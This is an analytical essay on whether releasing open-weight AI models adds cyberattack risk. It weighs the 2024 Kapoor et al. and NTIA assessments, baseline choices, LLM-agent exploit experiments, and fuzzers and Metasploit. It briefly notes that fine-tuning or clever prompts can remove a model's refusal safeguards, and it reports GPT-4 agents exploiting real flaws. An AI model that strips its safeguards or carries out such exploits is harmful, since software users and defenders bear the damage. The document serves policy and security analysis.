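# Cyberattacks as a test case for the marginal risk of open foundation models

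## Open models, cyberattacks and the idea of marginal risk

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. Most people use these models through an app or programming interface that the developer controls, and a model available only in this way is called closed. Some developers instead put the trained model itself on the internet, where anyone can download, run and change it. This is an open-weight model, which authors in 2024 usually called an "open foundation model". Since about 2023, researchers and governments have argued over whether releasing models this way makes cyberattacks worse.

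Much of the argument depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond a stated baseline. The baseline is the older tools, closed models or earlier open-weight models that attackers and defenders could already use. Two assessments from 2024 became standard references. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for one kind of cyber misuse, the automated discovery of software flaws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights.

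### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. To answer a prompt, a program combines it with billions of these numbers in a long series of calculations. The program can be fairly short, and anyone who has it and the weights has the working model.

Training is the expensive part of producing a model, and someone who downloads the weights avoids that cost. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of processor time at February 2024 cloud prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, puts the cost for today's leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. "Open-weight" is a narrower label than "open source", since the developer may keep the training data and code private and attach licence conditions, but this makes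 little difference to the cyber question because a criminal can ignore a licence.

Publishing a model's weights gives access to almost anyone with suitable hardware and some skill. Attempts to limit who may download them have not worked well. Meta offered its first LLaMA models in March 2023 to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights quickly leaked.

Users can also alter the model by training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), compressing it to run on cheaper machines or merging it with another model, all for far less than it costs to train a new one. A small firm can use these methods to adapt a model to a minority language, and an attacker can use fine-tuning to undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The NTIA noted that closed models share this weakness to a lesser degree. Users can sometimes get around their safeguards with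 clever prompts, and some developers offer fine-tuning as a service.

Open models also give their users privacy. A hospital can run a downloaded model on patient records without sending them to anyone, and an attacker can do the same with stolen source code. The developer of a closed model sees the requests and can block an account, whereas the developer of an open-weight model by default sees nothing. However, companies that host open models know which models their customers run, and the largest models tend to need commercial data centres. So almost all oversight is lost when a small model runs on a laptop, but some probably remains for a very large one.

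The developer also cannot take back a model after releasing it. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but people who already have the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for highly cyber-capable models.

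### How an attack and a defence proceed

A typical technical attack makes use of a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. (The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC, also counts features and user error as vulnerabilities, but the debate over open models is mostly about flaws.)

In an invented example, many hospitals run a file-transfer program that copies the name of each incoming file into a fixed-size space. Its author forgot to check the length, so a long enough name spills into neighbouring memory and overwrites data the program relies on. Somebody has to notice this flaw, perhaps by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means feeding the program many generated inputs and watching for crashes.

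An attacker who has found the flaw still needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that makes use of the flaw. Writing one can be much harder than finding the flaw. The attacker must then get the exploit to a hospital that runs the program and has left it accessible to the attacker. Once inside, the attacker moves between machines, tries to keep access, and finally steals, encrypts or destroys data.

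Sources divide this sequence differently. Highland Council's leaflet for local organisations, *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, lists four stages (survey, delivery, breach and affect), while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* starts its "cyberattack chain" with reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. However the sequence is divided, the attacker needs every stage to work, and a model that helps a great deal with one stage may leave the rest as hard as before.

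Defence also begins with someone finding the flaw. The software's maker then writes a fix and ships it as an update, and users install it. Willis (2025), who leads Google's vulnerability-research team Project Zero, pointed out that end users are protected only once they install the update. Fixes for the chips and drivers inside a phone require an extra step, because the chip maker gives its fix to the phone maker, which must build it into its own update before any customer benefits. Willis calls that delay the "upstream patch gap".

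The ordinary patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. The news site The Record explains that this period is dangerous because attackers know about the flaw by then and anyone who has not updated is still exposed. In the invented case, the hospitals might take weeks to install the new version, and an attacker can compare it with the old one to see what changed.

Timing therefore matters a good deal to the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given advance helps attackers or defenders more. The developer of a closed model can create a defender-first window by giving selected defenders access before the model, or an equivalent, is generally available. Publishing the weights gives everyone access at the same time. Defenders may also gain time from the release lag, the unplanned delay between the release of a closed model and that of the first open-weight model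 with comparable performance. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems.

Automated vulnerability discovery, which uses a program instead of a human reader to find flaws, is the first step for both the attacker and the defender. People disagree about it in large part because the maintainer of the hospital program and the thief would run the same search on the same code. Malware is software written to do harm, such as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The attacker uses it in the later stages, delivery and the work inside the network, while the hospital has no use for ransomware. Malware may not need a software flaw at all if the attacker can persuade an employee to open an attachment.

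Kapoor and colleagues therefore wrote that malware needs a separate analysis, and complained that researchers who discuss the cyber risks of open models often lump different threats together. A low estimate for vulnerability discovery does not imply a low estimate for malware or for exploit writing, which is easy to forget because it comes straight after discovery. A longer list of flaws is of little use to an attacker who cannot exploit them, so discovery matters much more when the model also writes the exploits.

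### Total risk and marginal risk

As an invented example, if a country would suffer 100 serious cyber incidents a year without a model's release and 104 with it, the marginal risk of the release is 4 incidents a year. The marginal risk would still be 4 if the figures were 1,000 and 1,004, so a low marginal risk is compatible with a high total risk.

Expressing the increase in risk as a percentage adds to the confusion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Counting incidents is also a simplification, since risk includes severity as well as likelihood, and four attacks on power stations would usually do more harm than four attacks on web shops.

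Marginal risk matters because it is the only risk that a decision about release can change. If attackers without access to a new model would turn to a substitute, meaning another route to a comparable capability, withholding the model prevents few attacks and deprives legitimate users of something useful. The NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Marginal risk can also be more practical to assess. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, while comparisons can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

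Marginal risk is still hard to estimate, because one of the two numbers being compared is always a guess. Before a model is released, researchers have to guess how many attacks will occur with it available, and afterwards they have to guess how many would have occurred without it. Incident counts do not settle the question either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance or simply from better detection.

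### Choosing the baseline

The margin also depends on what the 100 incidents include. Suppose they already include attacks in which criminals use closed models and earlier open-weight models. There would be 95 incidents without the earlier open-weight models, and 80 without any AI models.

| What attackers have in the baseline | Incidents a year in the baseline | Margin if the total after release is 104 |
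|---|---|---|
| Older tools, closed models and earlier open-weight models | 100 | 4 |
| Older tools and closed models | 95 | 9 |
| Older tools only | 80 | 24 |

Three analysts could count correctly and still report 4, 9 and 24 for the same release. The 24 is the contribution of AI as a whole, and the new model accounts for only part of it.

The NTIA's definition tends to produce the smallest estimate of marginal risk. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and less capable AI models, and additional to what already published weights make possible. AI companies use more varied baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. Williams and colleagues found the comparison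 with competitors odd by the standards of other industries, since it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

A baseline that includes the latest releases also changes with each new one. If ten successive releases each add 4 incidents, the total rises from 100 to 140, but the marginal risk measured for each release is only 4 incidents. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a similar argument and asks developers to state whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

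Open weights make the problem worse, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Once a model's weights are published, the model remains part of every later baseline, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model, which can lower the baseline again.

But a fixed, pre-AI baseline would attribute to the new model harm that attackers could already do with last year's models, and blocking the release would not bring the country back to 80 incidents. The recent baseline therefore seems right for a decision about one release. Deciding how much risk from AI to accept overall also requires tracking the total. The NTIA relies on marginal risk, yet it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

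### Why the question arose in 2023 and 2024

Concern about open release predates today's models. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and released progressively larger versions until November because it feared mass-produced disinformation. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the company found no evidence of misuse during that time. But after the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were released in August 2022, users easily bypassed its filters, and pornographic images resembling real people spread across the internet. After the LLaMA leak of March 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had released the model.

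President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One of its examples was a model that enables "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Discovery and exploitation are separate stages of an attack, and the academic assessment that followed in February 2024 considered only discovery. Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and report on dual-use models with widely available weights. The NTIA did this work.

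At the time, some researchers expected open weights to help science, competition and outside scrutiny, while others expected them to help people who produce disinformation, run scams or want to build biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 that included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, thought the two sides were often arguing about different things, because earlier studies had covered different parts of the problem under different assumptions. In their example from biology, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but much of that information is also on the public internet.

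Most respondents to the NTIA's consultation favoured judging open models by their marginal risk. Supporters included Mozilla, Microsoft, Meta and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. Meta asked for a comparison with both older technologies and closed models. It had published the Llama weights, so it had an obvious interest in the answer. That is a reason to check what an assessment includes in its baseline, though it does not make the comparison wrong.

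## The 2024 academic assessment of automated vulnerability discovery

Kapoor and colleagues released their assessment on 27 February 2024 as a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report new experiments. They listed seven ways people might misuse open models, from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and examined one earlier study of each. They found that six of the seven studies lacked something needed to show that open models add risk. They then applied their own method to two cases, automated vulnerability discovery and sexual images altered without the subject's consent, and called both analyses preliminary. The earlier cyber study dealt with malware, so their verdict on vulnerability discovery is based on their own analysis, which fills one column of a table.

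### The six steps

The 2024 assessment uses a method adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, how, and what stands in their way. The method has six steps: threat identification, existing risk, existing defences, evidence of marginal risk, ease of defence, and uncertainty and assumptions.

Threat identification means naming the misuse and the people who would commit it. For vulnerability discovery, the assessment briefly identifies the misuse as automating the search for flaws, and the possible attackers as individual hackers, small groups or state-sponsored teams. In a blog post accompanying the paper, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an analysis would look very different for individuals and for well-resourced groups, yet they reach a single conclusion about cyber risk for all of them. A state agency with its own researchers may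 gain little from a free model that spots simple flaws. Someone who cannot read code may gain a lot, or may gain nothing because they don't know how to use the answer.

Existing risk is what attackers can do without open models. According to the 2024 assessment, attackers have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. The assessment also says that the risk depends heavily on the attacker's resources, and that sophisticated attackers already automate the search for flaws, for example with fuzzing and Metasploit, a free framework for testing a system's security by attacking it. It also cites a catalogue of attack techniques from the non-profit MITRE, which includes the use of closed foundation models to find flaws. Existing risk therefore includes attacks that use closed models as well as older tools.

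The 2024 assessment lists defence in depth first among existing defences. This means protecting a system in several layers, so that a flaw in one does not give an attacker access to the rest. Defenders can also run vulnerability discovery tools on their own software and fix what they find, if they have the resources. Some companies pay outsiders to report flaws (a "bug bounty"), which, according to the assessment, shifts the balance somewhat towards defence.

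The evidence of marginal risk involves two comparisons, one of which is with a world without open models. For that comparison, the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability discovery with open models. Sellers on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, were advertising tools that supposedly did this, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models.

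The comparison with closed models depends on whether monitoring can detect misuse. Looking for a flaw is not in itself misuse, so a closed model's provider may be unable to tell whether a request comes from a maintainer or an attacker. To illustrate this, Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a function from Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small devices. The function had a known buffer overflow, the same type of flaw as in the invented hospital program, and both models identified it.

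The demonstration works well as an illustration of the monitoring problem, since nothing in the question reveals who is asking. It is much weaker as evidence of what the models could do. Somebody had already picked the faulty function out of a large body of code, and the authors asked what the vulnerabilities were, which presupposes that there are some. A model that raised the same alarm about every function would have passed. Tests that mix safe and unsafe code were less flattering to the models. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, report that the best language models scored only about 30% on PrimeVul, a benchmark of labelled code, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. (They also criticise the quality of such benchmarks' labels, so the true figure may differ.)

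When judging a request, a provider can also consider how many requests the customer makes, whether the customer later asks for a working exploit, and who the customer is. The 2024 paper claims only that it is unclear whether providers would reliably identify misuse, which is fair. But unreliable monitoring can still stop some attackers, and the marginal risk of an open release includes the attacks that monitoring would have stopped.

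On ease of defence, the authors expected defenders to adopt language models as they had adopted earlier automated tools. They cite 2023 work by Liu and others that used language models to help OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, reach more of the code under test. Models can also monitor running systems for signs of an attack, and Google had built one into its malware-scanning service VirusTotal to explain what a suspicious file does. The authors' central claim is that fast automated analysis helps defenders more than attackers, whether the model is open or closed, because defenders have better access to the systems.

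Defenders have some advantage from access to their own systems and code. A hospital's security team can read its own logs and settings, and a software company can test code before anyone outside has seen it. The advantage is smaller for open-source software, where the attacker and the maintainer read the same code. This access helps defenders find flaws and notice attacks, but someone still has to write the fix and get every user to install it.

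Guo and colleagues, who include Dawn Song, a co-author of the 2024 paper, conclude the opposite for the short term. They expect AI to help attackers more, partly because an attacker loses little when an attack fails and can run it again, whereas a faulty automatic patch can break a working system, so a person has to check it first. Installing fixes is also slow (they cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems), and they found no research on using AI for that stage. Their conclusion conflicts with the claim that defenders gain more, but it is compatible with a low marginal risk from open release, because their baseline is traditional attack methods and they consider open and closed models together.

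Under uncertainty and assumptions, Kapoor and colleagues state three assumptions behind their analysis of marginal risk and ease of defence:

1. Defenders will keep better access than attackers to the best vulnerability discovery tools, including tools built on open models.
2. Defenders will invest in using these tools to update their security practices.
3. The offence-defence balance will not change dramatically as models become more capable.

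The 2024 assessment concluded that the current marginal risk of open models for vulnerability discovery is low, and that defenders have several ways to address that risk, including AI.

### What falls if an assumption fails

All three assumptions concern the future, so even if they had all failed by 2026, the verdict that open models posed a low "current" marginal risk could still have been correct in February 2024. But it could no longer be used to judge later and stronger models.

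The assumption that defenders have better access is a little odd, because publishing the weights gives attackers and defenders the same model. Any lead defenders have must come from something else, such as private source code, more computing power or early access to a stronger closed model. If they lose that lead, the claim that they gain more from AI than attackers do loses its main support, and attackers will find some flaws first. This would not affect the observation that nobody had seen misuse in early 2024.

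The assumption is also slightly awkward for supporters of open release, since one way to keep defenders ahead is to keep the best model closed for a while. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026) found in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that these firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. Such programmes also weaken the argument about monitoring, because a company that selects its customers in advance has much less need to guess their purpose from their questions about code.

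Investment is a separate condition because a defender can have a tool and never run it. Without investment, the analysis of ease of defence describes only what defenders could do. The marginal risk might then stay low for a bank with a large security team but rise sharply for a small clinic, so a single verdict would not fit both. The clinic may not have to run the tools itself, because it benefits if the makers of its software run them and it installs the updates. The investment that matters most is therefore probably that of software makers and maintainers.

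The assumption about the offence-defence balance is the broadest, and it comes close to assuming the answer, because a large part of assessing a stronger open model is finding out whether it would help attackers much more than defenders. If the balance does change, past experience with automated tools is no longer a good guide, and the low estimate cannot carry over to the new model even where defenders have excellent tools and use them. For example, if a model could turn any published fix into a working exploit within an hour, attackers could exploit unpatched systems for almost the whole time between the fix's release and its installation, however promptly maintainers had found and fixed the flaw.

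In April 2026, AISI reported that two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing. Such a jump does not by itself change the balance between attackers and defenders, because defenders can use strong models too. But the 2024 assessment's assumption was about a period of improving models, and improvements this large are a good reason to check it again.

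### Why altered intimate images came out differently

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same six steps to sexual images altered without consent and reached the opposite verdict, a "considerable" marginal risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older machine-learning techniques to generate more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing risk does not explain the difference in verdicts, because an analyst who considered only that step could have argued that open image models merely repeat what was already possible, much as the paper suggests for vulnerability discovery.

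The existing defences were somewhat weaker for images. The software already ran on ordinary consumer devices and had spread widely, and the authors doubted that efforts within open-source communities would do enough to reduce its use. Defenders mostly had to act after somebody made an image, for example by getting platforms to take it down.

The largest difference is in the evidence of marginal risk. Over the previous two years, people had used open models to make vast numbers of altered images, and several documented incidents had caused clear harm. Open models had also made it possible for a user to fine-tune a model to produce sexual images of a particular person, and people with no expertise could then use the fine-tuned model.

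The comparison with closed models also gave opposite results for image generation and vulnerability discovery. The provider of a closed image generator can refuse to make sexual images of real people without turning away many legitimate customers. Users can easily get around the same restriction in an open model, so an open release removes a protection that does some good. But a provider that refused to look for flaws in code would turn away defenders along with attackers.

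Cyberattacks are also easier to defend against than fake images, which widens the gap between the two risks. A software company can run a flaw-finding model before an attacker does, but nobody can protect themselves from a fake image by generating more images. Many of the image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so the assessment considered it generally infeasible to stop them from spreading. It favoured action against models tailored to this abuse and against distribution of the images. Among its stated assumptions was that even robust safeguards in future models would not stop people from misusing the models already released.

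### Why nobody had seen cyber misuse

Some of the difference in evidence may come from visibility. An altered image usually does its harm by circulating, so victims, journalists and researchers can see it. An attacker who finds a flaw by running a model on a private computer may leave no sign that a model was used.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten attackers had each succeeded with an open model, and that each case had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, about 60%. For ten cases of image abuse with a 50% chance each, it would be 0.5<sup>10</sup>, about 0.1%. A lack of reports would then be strong evidence that the ten cases of image abuse had not happened, but only weak evidence that the ten successful attacks had not.

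Even if there was almost no misuse, the reason matters for predicting the risk from later models. Attackers may have ignored open models because their existing tools were good enough, which is roughly the account in the 2024 paper, or because the open models of the time were too weak to help. Both explanations imply a low marginal risk for February 2024. If existing tools were good enough, the marginal risk stays low as open models improve, at least until the models overtake those tools. But if the models were too weak, their weakness no longer limits the risk once a stronger model comes out.

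An experiment from April 2024 suggests that open models were then much weaker than OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 at exploiting known software flaws. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly known flaws, most of them in open-source software, and reproduced them in an isolated environment. They gave each model a public description of the flaw, along with a web browser, a command line and other tools. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. The older closed model GPT-3.5 and all eight open models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B, exploited none.

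Exploiting a flaw from its description is a different task from discovering one. When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in a third of cases but exploited only 1 of the 15. They did not run this harder test on the open models, which had already failed with the descriptions. GPT-4 was thus much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, so an assessment of discovery alone covers the task at which the best model tested was weaker.

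A follow-up experiment, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), came closer to testing discovery. A team of GPT-4 agents, given no descriptions of the flaws, exploited 42% of a set of real flaws within five tries and succeeded in 18% of single tries. The open models again exploited none. Some of their failures were refusals (31% for a Llama model), which reflect safeguards more than lack of skill, but they also often repeated the same wrong approach.

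The experiments support the low estimate of marginal risk for early 2024 but weaken the reasons for it. Open models added nothing for attackers in these tests because they could not do the tasks, so the results are little evidence of whether defenders could have coped with a model capable of them. GPT-4 could already do some of the tasks, so the low estimate was likely to last only until open models caught up. Kapoor and colleagues did not estimate how long that would take.

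Kapoor and colleagues' three cyber assumptions also leave out cost, although their general description of the sixth step notes that forecasts of falling running costs would affect how far misuse can scale. Fang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert who needs half an hour at $50 an hour. These are rough figures for one closed model and 15 flaws. Still, a model can add risk without any new capability if it makes existing kinds of attack cheap enough for many more people to attempt.

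### Conceded limits and later views

Kapoor and colleagues did not present their method as a rule for deciding which models to release. It provides no way to weigh a release's benefits against its marginal risk, or to measure what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It covers only known kinds of risk, not what they call "unknown unknowns". An analyst can use it to identify where several organisations need to act together, but it cannot make them do so. In their blog post, they also warned readers not to treat minimal marginal risk today as "absolute evidence" that risks will not arise later.

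The word "low" is probably too strong even for 2024. The paper's abstract lists cyberattacks among the areas where research is insufficient to characterise marginal risk. That is consistent with a verdict of "low" for vulnerability discovery, which is only one part of a cyberattack. But the main evidence about discovery was that the authors knew of no misuse, and "not yet shown" would have described that evidence better.

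The assessment recommends that policymakers consider further interventions once research has reduced the uncertainty and shown that the marginal risks are large enough to warrant concern. There is a case for waiting, since restrictions on open models also have drawbacks. But waiting means that a lack of evidence counts in favour of release, and nobody can withdraw the weights if evidence of serious risk emerges after release.

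Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues republished the paper in July 2024 as *Position*, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference. They made small changes to the abstract, such as replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 as an example of an open model, but left its statements about marginal risk unchanged.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped write the 2024 assessment, returned to cyber risk in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Part of their argument is unchanged. They write that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, that these tools were free to anyone, and that defenders made better use of them because they had deeper access to the systems being tested.

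In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan express less confidence about the offence-defence balance than the 2024 paper did. They write that AI "might once again upset" it, and they do not expect a smooth transition by default. As a precedent, they cite the early internet, when worms spread through networks and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk because their defences are weak. They call for public investment in helping such organisations find and fix their flaws, and stress that these efforts "are not automatic". The 2024 paper assumed that defenders would invest, but Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have largely failed to do so.

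Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose strict limits on open models, but for a different reason. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable closed ones by a few months at most, so restrictions could delay attackers only briefly. Enforcing those restrictions, they argue, would require ever wider government control over AI research and products. This argument can hold even if the marginal risk of a release is high, as long as the delay is too short to justify the restrictions. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that evaluations before a model's release could give defenders more time to prepare if governments do them well.

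## Fuzzers and Metasploit as the comparison

The low 2024 estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on what attackers could already do with free tools. Kapoor and colleagues name fuzzers and Metasploit, and the NTIA also subtracts what other technologies make possible when it defines marginal risk. If these tools already do most of what an open model does, the model adds little risk. But fuzzers and Metasploit do very different jobs, and neither carries out a whole attack.

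### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

The simplest fuzzers feed a program random input. Most random input fails the program's first checks, so the code behind those checks goes untested. Modern fuzzers such as AFL, first released in 2013, and its successor AFL++ are coverage-guided. They record which parts of the program each input reaches and build on the inputs that reach new parts.

Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, and AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* describe much the same loop. For the invented hospital file-transfer program, it would go like this:

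1. A tester writes a fuzz target, a short function that passes the fuzzer's input to the code under test, and builds the program with extra instructions that record which code runs.
2. The tester supplies a few ordinary files as starting inputs, called seeds.
3. The fuzzer picks one and changes it slightly, for example by flipping bits or duplicating a block.
4. It runs the program on the changed file and records each "edge", a step from one block of code to the next.
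5. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the file for the tester to examine. If the file reached a new edge, the fuzzer keeps it for further changes.
6. The fuzzer returns to step 3, and repeats this hundreds of times a second for days or weeks.

Eventually a duplicated block makes the file name too long, and the program writes past the end of the fixed space set aside for it. This may not crash the program immediately, so testers usually add a sanitizer, a checker that stops the program when it misuses memory.

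Coverage feedback can cut a fuzzer's search from months to seconds. Suppose the program begins by comparing four bytes of an input file, one at a time, with fixed values. Random guessing would need about 256<sup>4</sup>, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average, which takes 99 days at 500 runs a second. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the file once the first byte is right and moves on to the next byte. If it tries every value of each byte in turn, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts, or about two seconds.

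### What fuzzers find and miss

Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for widely used open-source software, since 2016. Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 bugs that it found in 316 projects up to October 2020. About 52% mainly made the program crash or stall. Another 23% were errors such as integer overflows, which an attacker can sometimes exploit, and 14% could expose data in memory. Only 2%, or 438 bugs, were buffer overflow writes, the type of flaw in the hospital program, which can let an attacker run their own code. Most of what a fuzzer finds is therefore of limited use to an intruder.

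A fuzzer tests only the code that its fuzz targets reach. GStreamer, which handles audio and video on many Linux computers, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, GStreamer had two active fuzzers covering about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers.

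Fuzzers can also miss flaws in code they reach. In one of GitHub's examples, a fuzzer ran a faulty function 1,910 times without triggering its error, which occurs only when one field equals 4,312. Other flaws appear only with gigabytes of input, or after more running time than fuzzers normally allow.

The most important bugs that fuzzers miss are probably logic flaws, where the program runs without crashing but does the wrong thing. If the hospital program let any logged-in user fetch any patient's file, it wouldn't crash, so the fuzzer would report nothing. The security firm Trail of Bits reports that its AI-assisted bug hunt found a real logic flaw in go-jose, a library that checks digital signatures. The library accepted some forged signatures.

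Fuzzers do catch some logic flaws, such as an arithmetic error in OpenSSL (Google, 2017). A tester can add a check that crashes the program when the result of a calculation is wrong. A check for who should see which file is much harder to write, because the answer depends on the application's own rules.

### What Metasploit does

Metasploit is mainly a collection of ready-made exploits for known flaws. A security tester picks the module for a particular flaw, names the system to test, and chooses what should happen if the exploit works. Metasploit also has scanners that check whether a machine has a known flaw. It includes a few simple fuzzers, but people don't mainly use it to find new flaws.

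The 2024 paper's term "vulnerability detection" can mean either finding a known flaw on a particular machine or finding an unknown flaw in code. Metasploit is a reasonable baseline for scanning machines but a poor one for discovering new flaws, which is what most of the argument is about.

Metasploit is a much better baseline for exploitation, a stage that the 2024 assessment left out. It lets someone who could never write an exploit run one that an expert has packaged. Plenty of other exploit code is also public. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite a count of more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws catalogued in 2025, though AI-generated code of doubtful quality may inflate such counts. So a model that exploits known flaws adds most where nobody has published a working exploit. GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws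 in 2024, but this would be weaker evidence of marginal risk if Metasploit already had modules for those 13.

### The argument from precedent

Kapoor and Narayanan argue from precedent that fuzzers were free to everyone for years, yet defenders gained more from them than attackers did. If an open model that finds flaws is just another automated tool, it should also help defenders more.

There is good evidence that defenders gained a lot. By May 2025, Google's OSS-Fuzz service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to its project page. Ding and Le Goues found that the median bug was detected five days after it was introduced, and that the median fix took another 5.3 days. An attacker running the same fuzzer would often have had less than two weeks to find and exploit the flaw.

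These medians leave out the flaws that OSS-Fuzz missed, which may have lasted for years. In the study, 22% of the bugs were still unfixed, half of them for more than 437 days. OSS-Fuzz normally publishes a bug after 90 days even if nobody has fixed it, so attackers could read about most of these. Ding and Le Goues warn that such reports are an easy starting point for an attack. However, testers could not reliably reproduce about half of the unfixed bugs, so the list was probably less useful to attackers than its length suggests.

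Defenders also needed more than a free tool to succeed. ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick, two programs for processing images, had already been fuzzed and audited a lot before two researchers added them to OSS-Fuzz. Gaynor, one of the two, writes in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that the service found security issues within hours and more than 425 in total. Fuzzers had been available all along. The difference was probably that Google supplied the computing power and kept the search running. It also reported the results privately to people who could fix them. An open model comes with none of this support, so the precedent holds only if somebody provides it again.

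Much less is known about attackers. A criminal group or exploit broker has no reason to publish how it found a flaw. Pesoli and colleagues point out that exploit labs, government contractors and brokers have searched the same mature software for more than two decades. They cite Google's count of 90 zero-days (flaws that attackers use before a fix exists) in 2025, but nobody can tell from that count how many were found by fuzzing. The 13,000 fixed vulnerabilities show that fuzzing helped defenders a great deal, but without a figure for attackers, they don't show that it helped defenders more than attackers.

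Market prices offer some indirect evidence that decades of free fuzzers have not made attacks on iPhones and Chrome cheap. In 2024 the exploit buyer Crowdfense was reportedly offering $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome ones. These prices are for exclusive, working attacks, and they had risen as companies made their products harder to break into.

This has at least two possible explanations, with different implications for AI. Perhaps defenders used fuzzers to remove the easy flaws, as Kapoor and Narayanan's argument suggests, in which case they could do the same with open models. Or perhaps attackers gained little because fuzzers helped with only one stage, and turning a flaw into a working attack stayed slow and expensive. That protection disappears if a model can do the later stages as well. Both explanations are probably partly right. Pesoli and colleagues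 lean towards the second. They write that fuzzing and similar tools lowered the cost of finding certain flaws, but high-end research stayed expensive because so much work remained after a fuzzer had produced a crash.

### Adding language models to OSS-Fuzz

The early language-model work cited in the 2024 paper tried to fix the coverage problem. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) explained that OSS-Fuzz reached only about 30% of a project's code on average, largely because people had to write the fuzz targets by hand. Google's system found poorly tested code and prompted a language model to write a target for it. The system then ran the target or, if it did not compile, sent the errors back to the model for another attempt.

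The best result was for tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, where coverage rose from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to match this. Another generated target rediscovered a known flaw in OpenSSL, but Google reported no new vulnerabilities from the experiment. Because the model only wrote test code and the fuzzer searched for flaws, the experiment supported the 2024 paper's claim that language models could help defenders but provided little evidence about models that search for flaws themselves.

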